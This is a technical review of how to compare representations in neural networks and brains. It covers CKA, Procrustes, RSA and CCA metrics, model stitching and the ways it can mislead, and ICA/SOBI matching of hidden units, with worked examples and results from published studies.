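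Many researchers had instead used 1 minus a similarity score as a distance, which can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose networks X and Y are 60 degrees apart, and network Z is 30 degrees from each. These angles satisfy the inequality. Subtracting their cosines from 1, however, puts X and Y 0.50 apart and Z only 0.13 from each, so the two distances through Z add up to about half the direct distance. A clustering program that links networks less than 0.2 apart would therefore put X and Y in the same cluster through Z, despite the distance of 0.50 between them.

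The triangle inequality also makes an average more informative, because if every network in a collection lies within a distance r of a central representation, no two networks can be more than 2r apart. To find the midpoint between two networks, one can rotate one activation matrix to fit the other and average them entry by entry. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* uses the same kind of alignment to find the shortest path between two representations.

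Williams and colleagues tested these ideas on recordings from 48 mouse brain regions and on 2,000 image classifiers from NAS-Bench-101, a database of 423,624 network designs. When they used 1 minus the Procrustes similarity as the distance, 17 of the 1,128 pairs of brain regions violated the triangle inequality with at least one other region. Among the classifiers' first layers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs had violations. RSA with Spearman's correlation had violations in 14 pairs of brain regions. Replacing the similarity with its angle removed the violations but changed the clustering of the brain regions only moderately, with the two clustering trees about 85 per cent similar.

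The researchers then gave each network or brain region a position in a space of about 20 dimensions, so that straight-line distances approximated the angles. For 95 per cent of pairs, the error was at most about 5 per cent for the brain regions and 10 per cent for the classifiers. A two-dimensional map distorted the distances much more.

These positions could serve as inputs to standard statistical methods. Anatomically related brain regions lay close together, and a regression on the positions predicted a region's place in the anatomical hierarchy. Classifiers that were close together at one layer also tended to be close at the others. Their positions predicted test accuracy moderately well even at the first layer, which had the same design in every network. The first layers could differ only because training had adjusted them to suit different later layers. This result links representational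 similarity to performance across many designs, but it doesn't show that two nearby networks compute the same function. Williams and colleagues warned that the geometry of a representation might be only loosely related to the algorithm a network uses.

The triangle inequality is not a reason to reject CKA, since the angle whose cosine is the CKA score also satisfies it.

### How the measures are related

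CKA adds the squares of the singular values of XᵀY, while the Procrustes similarity adds the singular values themselves. Each measure divides its sum by its own normalising factor so that identical layers score 1. For A and C, the smaller singular value contributes about 6 per cent of the Procrustes sum but less than half a per cent of the CKA sum.

Whitening the activations first turns both into versions of CCA. For two layers of the same width, the four measures fit into one table, with the scores for A and C in brackets:

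| | Add the singular values | Add their squares |
|---|---|---|
| Centred activations | Procrustes similarity (0.84) | Linear CKA (0.80) |
| Whitened activations | Mean canonical correlation (1) | Mean squared canonical correlation (1) |

The two unwhitened measures can differ much more. Networks C and D, which enlarge different units of A, have a Procrustes similarity of 0.20 on the four inputs but a linear CKA of 0.02. Yet C and D compute the same function, and each unit in one matches a unit in the other up to scale, which meets the strict standard of alignment that Yamins and Nayebi define for ReLU networks.

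Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, proved limits on the disagreement. If the activations in both layers vary along r independent directions, then

CKA / r ≤ s² ≤ r × CKA.

For C and D, r is 2 and s² is 0.039, just under the upper limit of 0.04. With hundreds of directions, the limits allow almost any combination of scores. In simulations, the two measures often differed by a factor of two or three.

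Harvey and colleagues also proved that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which physicists use to compare quantum states. Rotating one layer to fit the other therefore gives the same distance as comparing the tables directly. Comparing the tables also works for layers of different widths, and they showed that the distance is still a metric in that case.

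RSA turns out to be even closer to CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, started from the formula for the squared distance between two inputs,

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ.

Centring a table means subtracting the mean of each row and each column and adding back the overall mean. This removes Kᵢᵢ, which is constant along each row, and Kⱼⱼ, which is constant along each column, leaving −2 times the centred table of inner products. The factor of −2 cancels in the cosine of the angle between the two networks' tables, so RSA with squared distances and centring gives the same score as linear CKA.

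Without centring, the cosine between tables of squared distances can differ greatly from linear CKA. Suppose one network places three inputs at 1, −1 and 0 on a line, and another places them at 1, 1 and −2. The squared distances are 4, 1 and 1 in the first network and 0, 9 and 9 in the second. Linear CKA is 0, but the cosine between the uncentred tables is 1/3, the lowest value possible for any two sets of three points in a plane. The Pearson correlation between the same squared distances is −1. RSA with Pearson or Spearman correlation may therefore give a different result from CKA.

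The equivalence also covers nonlinear kernels. RBF CKA matches a form of RSA in which distances level off, so that all distant pairs count as about equally far apart. Williams notes that researchers can now apply statistical methods developed for either technique to the other, including known limits on the error from a finite number of inputs.

In *Mind over metrics*, published in The Transmitter in 2026, Williams advised neuroscientists to report several measures. The article describes linear CKA as the standard choice in machine learning but argues that no single number can capture every relevant kind of similarity. It also distinguishes similarity from prediction. One network's activations may accurately predict another's but not the reverse, for example if the first network has extra units for features that the second ignores.

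The choice of measures matters more than their number. Adding centred RSA with squared distances to linear CKA would give no new information, but adding CCA can. For layers A and C, a CCA score of 1 and a linear CKA of 0.80 together indicate that an invertible linear map relates them but stretches some directions more than others. This conclusion requires enough probe inputs to rule out a match by chance.

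## Joining the layers of two networks, from 2015

A score computed from recorded activations does not show whether one network's later layers could work with the other's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, presented at a conference in 2015, tested this directly by feeding the output of one image classifier's early layers into the later layers of another. They called the hybrids "Franken-CNNs" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network). Researchers now call the technique stitching.

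### How stitching works

The network that supplies the early layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the weights of both trained networks.
2. Cut each network after a chosen layer, often the same layer in both.
3. Put a small map T between the sender's front part and the receiver's back part. For an input x, the joined network computes back(T(front(x))).
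4. Fit T, and nothing else, on training data.
5. Measure the joined network's accuracy on new data and compare it with the receiver's own.

The stitching penalty is the joined network's error minus the receiver's error. Some researchers instead report relative accuracy, the joined network's accuracy as a percentage of the receiver's.

The map T between the two networks is usually affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant. In convolutional networks it is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the channels in the same way at every image position without moving information between positions. Researchers keep T simple because a sufficiently powerful map could turn almost any activations into any others. They also try an untrained sender, to check that T alone doesn't account for the result.

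To stitch network A's front to network C's back, T only has to multiply the first activation by ten. The joined network then computes exactly what C computes, so the penalty is zero, although the linear CKA between the two layers on the three probe inputs is 0.80. Two networks can also have a zero penalty and compute different functions. If A's second outgoing weight changes from 3 to −3, joining A's original front to the altered back still gives a zero penalty, because the hidden layer is the same.

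Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, describe what stitching adds to geometric measures. Appending 1,000 random units to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer, but T can give those units zero weight. A penalty of three percentage points also has a practical meaning, whereas the difference between a CKA of 0.8 and one of 0.9 is hard to interpret. The penalty can differ between the two directions of stitching, so it can show that one network's layers are better than another's. The choice of T also determines which transformations the comparison ignores. For example, shuffling the positions in an image layer leaves the CKA of the flattened activations unchanged, but a 1 × 1 convolution cannot undo the shuffle.

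Bansal and colleagues also considered retraining all of the receiver's later layers. That gives those layers so much freedom that the result can fail to distinguish a trained sender from a random one. A linear readout has too little freedom, so it does poorly on early layers whose information becomes useful only after further nonlinear processing.

### Joining networks with different training

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, which had an error of 43 per cent on ImageNet, as the receiver. Their three senders had similar designs but were trained on ImageNet, Places (a collection of scene photographs) or both. The table gives the joined networks' errors on ImageNet, in per cent.

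| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Places sender | Sender trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 46 | 47 | 46 |
| 3 | 46 | 50 | 47 |
| 4 | 46 | 54 | 49 |
| 5 | 50 | 65 | 52 |

The error was over 99 per cent when the layers were joined without a fitted map. Fitting a map made the first two layers nearly interchangeable, whatever data the network supplying them had been trained on, but the fifth layer of the Places network was still a poor substitute for AlexNet's own.

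Bansal and colleagues stitched pairs of networks with the same design but different random starting weights. On CIFAR-10 they tested residual networks of several widths and depths, a plain convolutional network and a vision transformer. The penalty was at most about three points at any layer. They conjectured that ordinary training almost always produces networks that can be stitched together in this way.

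Bansal and colleagues also compared supervised networks, which learn all their layers from labelled images, with self-supervised networks, which learn theirs from unlabelled images and use labels only to train a simple classifier on top. They stitched 50-layer residual networks trained on ImageNet with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SwAV and DINO) into a supervised network of the same design. The stitching penalty stayed within about five points. In a similar test with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, it never exceeded three points, even though the CKA between corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that a receiver couldn't use a layer.

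Other tests used the asymmetry. Layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from a narrow network did not improve a wide one. Early layers from networks trained only to tell animals from objects were as good as those from a network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 categories. Early layers from networks trained with half their labels randomised were also as good, but those from networks trained on entirely random labels were not.

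Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) independently reached similar conclusions in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*. They stitched pairs of 10-layer convolutional networks and pairs of 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, and pairs of Inception networks on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. The worst relative accuracy was 80 per cent, after the first convolution in the residual network. On CelebA, relative accuracy was between 99.8 and 100.1 per cent at every layer.

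An ImageNet sender kept 97.0 per cent of the CelebA receiver's accuracy even at the last layer tested. That figure overstates how well the networks match, because always giving the more common answer to each question already achieves 87.6 per cent on the same measure. The three points lost are about a quarter of the receiver's advantage over that rule.

### Fitting the map to the task or to the activations

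These high scores came from task-loss matching, which adjusts T so that the joined network's final outputs match a target as closely as possible. The target can be the true labels or, as Csiszárik and colleagues preferred, the receiver's own outputs. Direct matching instead chooses T to minimise ‖XT − Y‖, where X holds the sender's activations and Y the receiver's. The researcher runs the rest of the receiver only after fitting T, to see how well the substitute works.

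Direct matching usually gives lower accuracy than task-loss matching. At one layer of the Inception network, the ImageNet sender kept 98.4 per cent of the receiver's accuracy with task-loss matching and 93.5 per cent with direct matching. In the CIFAR-10 networks, direct matching worked well at many layers and failed badly at others. Lenc and Vedaldi had already found a similar effect when they fitted maps to compensate for upside-down images. From the third convolutional layer on, the maps that reproduced the activations more closely gave less accurate classifications. A small error in the activations can greatly reduce accuracy if the later layers are sensitive to changes in that direction, but least squares weights errors in all directions equally.

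Task-loss matching has the opposite problem. Suppose we stitch network A to itself. Direct matching finds the identity map, which changes nothing. But the map

(h₁, h₂) → (h₁ + 3h₂, −h₂)

gives the same outputs, because 2(h₁ + 3h₂) − 3h₂ = 2h₁ + 3h₂. For the input (0, 1), the later layer now receives (3, −1), although A's ReLU units can never produce a negative activation. The output is right, but the match between the layers is gone.

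Csiszárik and colleagues produced a similar effect in a trained residual network. They stitched it to itself, started from the identity map, and trained the map both to preserve accuracy and to lower the CKA between the original and mapped activations. CKA fell below 0.7 while accuracy hardly changed. For comparison, stitched pairs of separately trained residual networks had an average CKA of 0.92. (*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) nevertheless shows that kernel alignment can bound the error after stitching.)

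A failed stitch is also ambiguous, because training may have missed a map that works. When Csiszárik and colleagues started from random maps, training sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, whereas starting from the direct-matching solution worked consistently. Li and colleagues had the same problem earlier, when they tried to predict units in deeper layers.

### Layers that match too many others

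Most early experiments joined corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, instead tried every pair of layers in 16 small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, covering all 256 ordered pairs of networks. A layer of the sending network could be joined with high accuracy to almost any layer of the receiving network at the same or an earlier relative depth, though they had expected it to fit only its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Untrained networks mostly failed the same test, so the map joining the layers could not by itself explain the high accuracy.

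Hernandez and colleagues proposed two explanations. Later layers may still contain most of the information in the image, or at least the category, which is all the map has to pass on. Alternatively, the map may be "hacking" the receiver by producing unusual activations that happen to lead to the right answer. They measured how far the mapped activations lay from the receiver's normal ones, but the results did not show which explanation was right.

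Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found much stronger evidence for hacking. They trained ten 18-layer residual networks and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, then ran Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test. They also ran an easier version within a single network, where the correct match for each layer is itself. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

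| Measure | Residual, same network | Transformer, same network | Residual, two networks | Transformer, two networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.8 | 24.2 | 35.3 | 10.0 |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66.4 | 11.9 |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100 | 100 | 92.5 | 25.2 |
| Linear CKA | 100 | 100 | 96.1 | 34.8 |

Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time for the residual networks and 8.3 per cent for the transformers. Task-loss matching often rated a layer as more similar to some other layer than to itself. Each fit started from the direct-matching solution, which passes this test perfectly, so training on the task must have caused the failure.

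They then trained detectors to distinguish a layer's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. After task-loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the mapped activations almost completely from the receiver's own. This sometimes happened even when a layer was joined to itself and the map began as the identity. But when direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors classified the mapped activations as normal.

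Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching as a measure of similarity. They would keep task-loss matching as evidence of dissimilarity, since two layers are unlikely to be compatible if even a map trained for the task cannot join them. Their criticism applies when the penalty is used to measure how similarly two layers represent the inputs, because a receiver can work well with the activations of a distant layer that represents them differently. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) studies the same question in large vision models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and also finds that how the map is trained matters.

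### Shortcuts through the map

Two networks may reach the same answers from different features of the input. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, constructed an example using handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver had learned to classify the digit while the colour varied at random, and one sender had learned to classify the colour while the digit varied at random. They then fitted and tested the map on images in which each digit had its own colour, so either feature gave the answer. At every layer tested, the joined network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

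The map only had to turn the sender's activations for a colour, such as red, into activations that the receiver classified as a digit, such as 0. It could even use a cue that neither network relied on. A network that has learned to ignore colour may still encode some colour information in its hidden layers, and a map trained on images where colour predicts the digit can use that information.

In a stricter test, Smith and colleagues trained the sender only on plain patches of colour and the receiver only on grey digits, then fitted and tested the map on the plain patches. The joined network classified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy, compared with the receiver's own 99.0 per cent on digits. They then replaced the sender with ten random vectors, one per class, and made 6,000 noisy copies of each. They could also stitch these copies into a digit classifier without losing accuracy.

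This is possible because an affine map can send ten points to any ten targets, as long as the points span nine dimensions. Once a sender has grouped its inputs into ten tight clusters, the map can assign each cluster to the right class, whatever the clusters represent. The same applies to harder tasks, and Smith and colleagues also stitched together networks trained on ImageNet and on birdsong. Using an untrained sender as a control doesn't guard against this problem, because an untrained network doesn't form such clusters.

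In the plain-colour and noise experiments, the researchers departed from normal practice by fitting the map on a task that the receiver had never learned, but the coloured-digit experiment followed normal practice. Its stimuli are confounded like those that misled RSA, and direct matching can fail in the same way. Suppose the sender's only hidden unit passes on x₁, the receiver's passes on x₂, and x₁ equals x₂ in every available example. The identity map then gives a perfect match, whether the layers are joined or matched directly.

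### Testing what the sender ignores

The example also suggests a remedy. The sender cannot distinguish (1, 0) from (1, 5), but the receiver responds to them differently, so no map from the sender's activations can reproduce both responses. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, search for such inputs automatically:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the original image.
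2. Fit the map on these substitute images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target.
3. Test the joined network on ordinary images.

If the receiver responds to something that the sender does not, the receiver's responses to the substitutes will vary in ways that the map cannot predict, and the joined network will do badly on the ordinary images. The true labels cannot serve as the target in step 2, because the sender responds almost identically to a substitute and its original, so a map fitted to the labels would be much the same with either. The researchers use this fact to check that their substitutes are good enough.

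They tested the method on 18-layer residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes of ImageNet, including versions with added shortcuts. They averaged each result over three sets of starting weights and measured how closely the joined network's class probabilities agreed with the receiver's. The new method distinguished networks that relied on different information but had appeared similar under ordinary stitching. It also showed less similarity between ordinary networks and networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause errors) than earlier studies had found.

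Images generated from noise can look nothing like photographs, so some of the disagreement may come from how the receiver responds to strange inputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for judging the results, and rely on cases where the right answer seems clear. The first version of their work, *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, appeared in 2025. Its title refers to a compromise between the two kinds of fitting, in which the map must reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut and at every later layer up to the one before the output.

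### Exchanging variables between networks

Stitching replaces a whole layer, whereas Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, exchanges only the part of the activations that carries a particular piece of information. Some of the networks read a series of 1 to 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Suppose the source network has read five symbols and the target network three. If the exchanged part holds the count, the target should now produce five responses.

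Each network has its own matrix Q, a rotation with an overall scale, which gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates. For source activations h_A and target activations h_B of the same width, the altered target activations are

h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A],

where D is a table with ones on the diagonal for the coordinates to exchange and zeros everywhere else. The formula rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to target, and rotates the result back so that the target can continue. Training adjusts only the matrices, so that exchanges within each network, and in both directions between them, have the predicted effect. The score is how often this happens in new cases.

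These requirements are stricter than those of ordinary stitching, where the map can use directions in the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's own behaviour. The method also scales better to large collections, since comparing ten networks takes ten matrices, whereas stitching every ordered pair takes 90 maps.

Grant applied the method to small recurrent networks and transformers that performed their tasks with more than 99.99 per cent accuracy. Depending on the task, the correct number of responses was the count itself, the remainder after dividing the count by four, or the count rounded to a multiple of three. Recurrent networks could encode numbers differently from task to task. In another experiment, the method revealed differences between versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model that Grant had trained to produce toxic or non-toxic text. To exchange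 a specific variable, researchers must predict what each exchange should do, which is straightforward for counting but much harder for most of what a language model does.

### Choosing connections from the weights

Fitting a separate map for every pair of layers takes a lot of computation. Balogh and Jelasity fitted about 40,000 maps, and their experiments took the equivalent of more than a year and a half on one graphics processor. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (Lin, Herbst and Jegelka, 2026) reduces the number of candidates by predicting similarity from the weights.

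Their system, PARIS, is a neural network that takes other networks as input. It represents everything that leads up to a layer as a graph, with hidden units as nodes and weights as connections. Reordering the units only relabels the nodes, so it does not affect the prediction. For attention heads, PARIS uses the product of the query and key matrices, which stays the same under the paired transformations that Zhao and colleagues described. PARIS does not fully account for the rescaling of ReLU units. Lin and colleagues trained it to predict CKA and other scores that they measured on one collection of networks, then applied it to networks not used in training, without running any inputs through them.

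In the stitching test, each method chose five of 20 possible connections to a given receiver, and the researchers fitted maps only for those five. On residual networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PARIS, which was trained without any stitching outcomes, found connections with a lower penalty than any other method limited to five choices, and came close to the result of trying all 20. High predicted similarity is therefore a useful guide to where stitching will work, although stitching can also work where CKA is low.

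One version of PARIS encodes each layer separately, and another examines both layers together. The joint version predicted similarity more accurately and chose better connections on CIFAR-100, but the separate version chose better connections on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues report that PARIS makes each comparison about 37 times faster. It must first be trained on many networks with known scores, so the speedup is worthwhile only for someone with a large collection to search.

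## Separating hidden activations into independent components, 2020 to 2023

CCA can detect information that two networks hold along different axes, but the directions it finds in one layer depend on the layer being compared with it. Independent component analysis (ICA) finds axes for each layer separately. If two networks mix the same underlying signals in different proportions, ICA may recover the signals from both, which a researcher can then match one by one. A group at Tokyo Denki University developed a comparison method based on this principle between 2020 and 2023.

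### Recovering signals from mixtures

*Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen and Oja, 2000) introduces the problem with two people talking at once in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices. If the weights were known, solving a pair of equations would recover the voices. ICA estimates both the weights and the voices from the recordings alone by assuming that the voices are statistically independent.

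In a hidden layer, the units take the place of the microphones. For each probe input, the model is

x = Ms,

where x lists the layer's centred activations, s lists the unknown components, and M is an unknown matrix of mixing weights. The basic version assumes that there are as many components as units and that M is invertible, so that s = M⁻¹x.

Two signals are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Network A's two units are independent over the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), because each value of the first occurs equally often with each value of the second. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees leaves the units uncorrelated but makes them dependent. When the first rotated unit is at its maximum of 0.71, the second is also 0.71, but when the first is zero, the second is either 0 or 1.41. *Independent component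 analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) uses the same four-point pattern to explain the difference between uncorrelated and independent signals.

ICA recovers components only up to order, sign and scale. Doubling a component and halving its column of M gives the same activations, as does reversing the sign of both or reordering the components along with their columns. Researchers usually settle the scale by giving every component a variance of 1. The order and sign remain arbitrary, so a comparison between two networks has to allow for differences in both.

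Like CCA, most ICA methods begin by whitening the activations, which makes them uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. If the components also have a variance of 1, the matrix that connects them to the whitened activations must be orthogonal, so the method only has to find a rotation, possibly with a reflection. This reduces the number of unknowns from 100 to 45 for ten units, and from four to a single angle for two units.

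Correlations cannot determine that angle, because whitened activations stay uncorrelated under any rotation, so the method needs another property of the components. If they all follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), their joint distribution in the whitened space is the same in every direction, and basic ICA cannot identify the angle. It can handle at most one Gaussian component.

These assumptions may not suit every network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations may contain more features than there are units, and that the features may not be independent. But researchers have since applied ICA even to language models, as in *ICA Lens* (2026), and Hyvärinen reports that ICA often gives useful components even when they are somewhat dependent.

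### Choosing the rotation with FastICA or SOBI

FastICA, an algorithm that Hyvärinen and Oja developed in the 1990s, looks for the weighted sums of its inputs whose distributions are furthest from Gaussian, because a sum of independent signals is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals themselves. One measure of how far a distribution is from Gaussian is kurtosis, which for a signal y with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average of y⁴ minus 3. A Gaussian signal has a kurtosis of zero.

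Once standardised, each of network A's units takes the values −1 and 1 equally often, so its kurtosis is 1 − 3 = −2. Each unit of the rotated layer takes the values −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so its kurtosis is 2 − 3 = −1. At an angle θ from the original axes, the kurtosis is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is furthest from zero at 0 and 90 degrees. Rotating the axes to either angle recovers network A's own units and raises the average correlation of the best one-to-one matching from 0.71 to 1.

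Because a few extreme values can distort kurtosis, FastICA normally uses other measures of distance from the Gaussian. It starts with a random list of weights w of length 1 and updates it by the rule

w ← average of [z g(w·z)] − average of [g′(w·z)] × w,

where z is the whitened activation pattern for one input, g is a function such as tanh, and g′ is its slope. It then rescales w to length 1 and repeats until the direction stops changing. To find further components, it keeps each new direction perpendicular to the earlier ones. The averages run over all the inputs, so their order has no effect.

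Second-order blind identification (SOBI), which Adel Belouchrani and other researchers introduced in 1997, uses the order of the activations to separate them into components. It treats the activations as a time series and computes the covariance between every unit at one step and every unit a fixed number of steps later, called the lag. Different components should have zero covariance at every lag, so SOBI looks for the rotation that brings the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices for several lags as close to zero as possible. This works only if the components differ in how they vary over time.

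Network A shows how much the order can matter. Suppose the four inputs repeat in a loop, in either of these orders:

| Order of inputs | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

In the first order, unit 1 changes at every step and unit 2 at every second step. Unit 1's correlation with its own next value is −1 and unit 2's is 0, so SOBI can separate them. In the second order, both units are on for two steps and off for two, with unit 2 one step behind. The two units have the same correlation with their own later values at every lag, so SOBI cannot determine the angle. FastICA gives the same answer for both orders.

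The choice of lags can also change the result. Pan, Matilainen and colleagues (2021), in *A review of second-order blind identification methods*, note that many applications use lags of 1 to 12, a choice with no theoretical basis. They also note that applying any invertible linear map to the original series leaves SOBI's components unchanged, apart from their signs and order. Networks A, B and C therefore yield the same components whenever SOBI can separate those components.

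### The 2020 pilot

In *Equivalence structure extraction on hidden layers of neural networks*, the Tokyo researchers Yamagishi, Takahashi and Satoh (2020) wanted to find equivalent parts of two hidden layers using equivalence structure extraction, which finds groups of series with the same patterns over time. They thought it would not work on the raw activations, because training tends to spread a single function, such as recognising size, over several units. They hoped that FastICA, an ICA algorithm, would separate the functions first.

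Their images came from dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that DeepMind generated from known attributes. One network learned to predict the size of a white shape and its horizontal and vertical position. A second learned to predict those three attributes and the type of shape. Each had four hidden units, the number that gave the smallest error. The researchers then arranged the images into two videos whose corresponding frames showed shapes of the same size and in the same position.

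FastICA separated three attributes in the first network and four in the second. Three of the second network's plots resembled those of the first, and Yamagishi and colleagues concluded that the remaining one probably represented the type of shape. They judged the resemblance by eye and did not then apply equivalence structure extraction.

The group had turned the images into videos because they thought FastICA required a time series. Hyvärinen and Oja's basic method does not use correlations over time, so the images could have been in any order as long as the frames still corresponded, though the order did matter in the group's next study.

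### Comparing components by distance

Satoh, Yamagishi and Takahashi (2023), in *Comparing feedforward neural networks using independent component analysis on hidden units*, replaced FastICA with SOBI and the visual comparison with a calculation:

1. Train two networks, which can have different numbers of hidden units, J₁ and J₂.
2. Show the first network a sequence of images and apply SOBI to its hidden activations, which gives components p₁ to p_J₁.
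3. Do the same with the second network, which gives components q₁ to q_J₂.
4. Compute the distance between every component of the first network and every component of the second.

Each component is a list with one value per image. Before comparing two components, the researchers standardise both to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The distance is then

d(p, q) = the smaller of ‖p − q‖ and ‖p + q‖.

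Taking the smaller value makes the distance ignore sign, which ICA leaves arbitrary. Comparing every pair deals with the arbitrary order.

These distances are easier to interpret as correlations. For N images, the squared length of a standardised component is N, and the inner product of two components is N times their correlation r. Expanding the square gives

d² = 2N(1 − |r|).

The experiments used 200 images, so d² = 400(1 − |r|). Two uncorrelated components are 20 apart, and a distance of 10 still corresponds to |r| = 0.75. Satoh and colleagues describe their matches as distances below 5, and their example match has a distance of 2.28, or |r| of about 0.99. A distance below 5 means |r| is above about 0.94, a much stricter threshold than the 0.5 that Li and colleagues used for individual units.

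Satoh and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no existing method used ICA to analyse the hidden layers of feedforward networks. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, had already applied FastICA to the last hidden layer of one, but to find the signals behind the data rather than to compare networks. They trained the network to tell which time window a data point came from. They proved that, under certain assumptions, its last hidden layer recovers a fixed function of each original signal, up to an invertible linear map, and they used ICA to undo that map. The proof gives a reason to expect that ICA can work on hidden activations, because training may undo the nonlinear part of the mixing and leave a linear mixture.

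### The three dSprites experiments

The 2023 experiments used 200 images, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes (square and ellipse), two colours (white and dim grey) and 25 positions. Every network had one hidden layer, and its outputs were weighted sums of the hidden activations. The researchers trained five networks at each width from one to ten hidden units and selected those with the smallest error. Every comparison used the same 200 images, in their numbered order, as the video.

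In the first experiment, both networks learned to report size, shape and colour, using sigmoid units. One had three hidden units and the other had ten. The second experiment compared the same ten-unit network with another ten-unit network, which had learned to report shape and position. In the third, the researchers compared the original ten-unit network with a network of three softplus units, which had learned size, shape and colour. (Softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU.)

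| Experiment | Hidden units | Targets in common | Matched components | Matched raw units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Different widths | 3 and 10 | Size, shape, colour | 3 | 1 |
| 2. Partly different targets | 10 and 10 | Shape | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Different activation functions | 10 and 3 | Size, shape, colour | 3 | 0 |

The last column is based on the same distance and threshold of 5, applied to the units' raw activations. Satoh and colleagues say only that the distance between the matched components in the second experiment was small. They interpret the matches in the first and third experiments as components for size, colour and shape, and the match in the second as a component for shape.

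They also measured the straight-line distance between the units' incoming weights. In the first experiment, the three-unit network's first unit was close to unit 1 of the wider network by this measure, at a distance of 0.437, but paired with unit 8 by activations. The nearest counterparts of the other two units were 2.85 and 4.28 away. In the second experiment, the smallest weight distance was 2.53, and in the third, comparing weights revealed no meaningful similarities.

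These comparisons show that SOBI found correspondences not visible in individual units or weights, but both are weak baselines. The weight comparison does not account for the sign-flip symmetry of sigmoid units, and matching single units cannot detect information spread over several of them. Researchers had been using CCA to detect such information since 2017 and CKA since 2019.

### What accurate outputs already guarantee

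Satoh and colleagues conclude that their method can assess whether two networks have similar internal processing. A simpler explanation for much of the agreement is that ICA may have recovered the targets on which the networks were trained. This explanation is inferred from the design of the experiments, and the study did not test it.

The three-unit sigmoid network makes the argument clearest. With three or more hidden units, the smallest mean squared error was about 10⁻⁵ on targets with a variance of 1, so the best networks' outputs were almost exactly right. If y lists the three targets, h the three hidden activations, V the outgoing weights and β the output biases, then

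y ≈ Vh + β.

The three targets vary independently over the 200 images, so none of them is a weighted sum of the others. V must therefore be invertible, and

h ≈ V⁻¹(y − β).

The activation of each hidden unit in this network is thus close to a weighted sum of size, shape and colour, and can hardly depend on position. The layer is a linear mixture of three independent, two-valued signals, which are the training targets. ICA was designed for almost exactly this situation.

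The effect of width fits the same explanation. The researchers found that the error fell sharply between two hidden units and three, and took this to mean that the task needs at least three. Two are too few because their weighted sums can vary in only two independent directions, so they must miss at least one third of the variance in three uncorrelated targets. No activation function or amount of training could bring the mean squared error below 0.33.

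The ten-unit network can hold other information, but its outputs were also accurate, so the same three targets must be weighted sums of its activations. CCA between the two networks would therefore find three canonical correlations close to 1, however differently the networks computed the targets from the pixels. The same holds for the softplus network if it was comparably accurate.

Research on regression networks suggests that training can make the hidden layer resemble the targets even more closely. In *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained networks on six datasets, including robot control, simulated driving and estimating age from photographs. By the end of training, the last hidden layer's activations lay almost entirely in a subspace with as many dimensions as targets. For example, when a network predicted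 only a person's age, its activations lay mostly along a single line.

This collapse occurred only with weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, though a small amount was enough. Satoh and colleagues trained their networks on the squared error alone, so there is no reason to expect that the ten-unit network collapsed to three dimensions. It could well have kept other information in the seven components that had no match in the first experiment.

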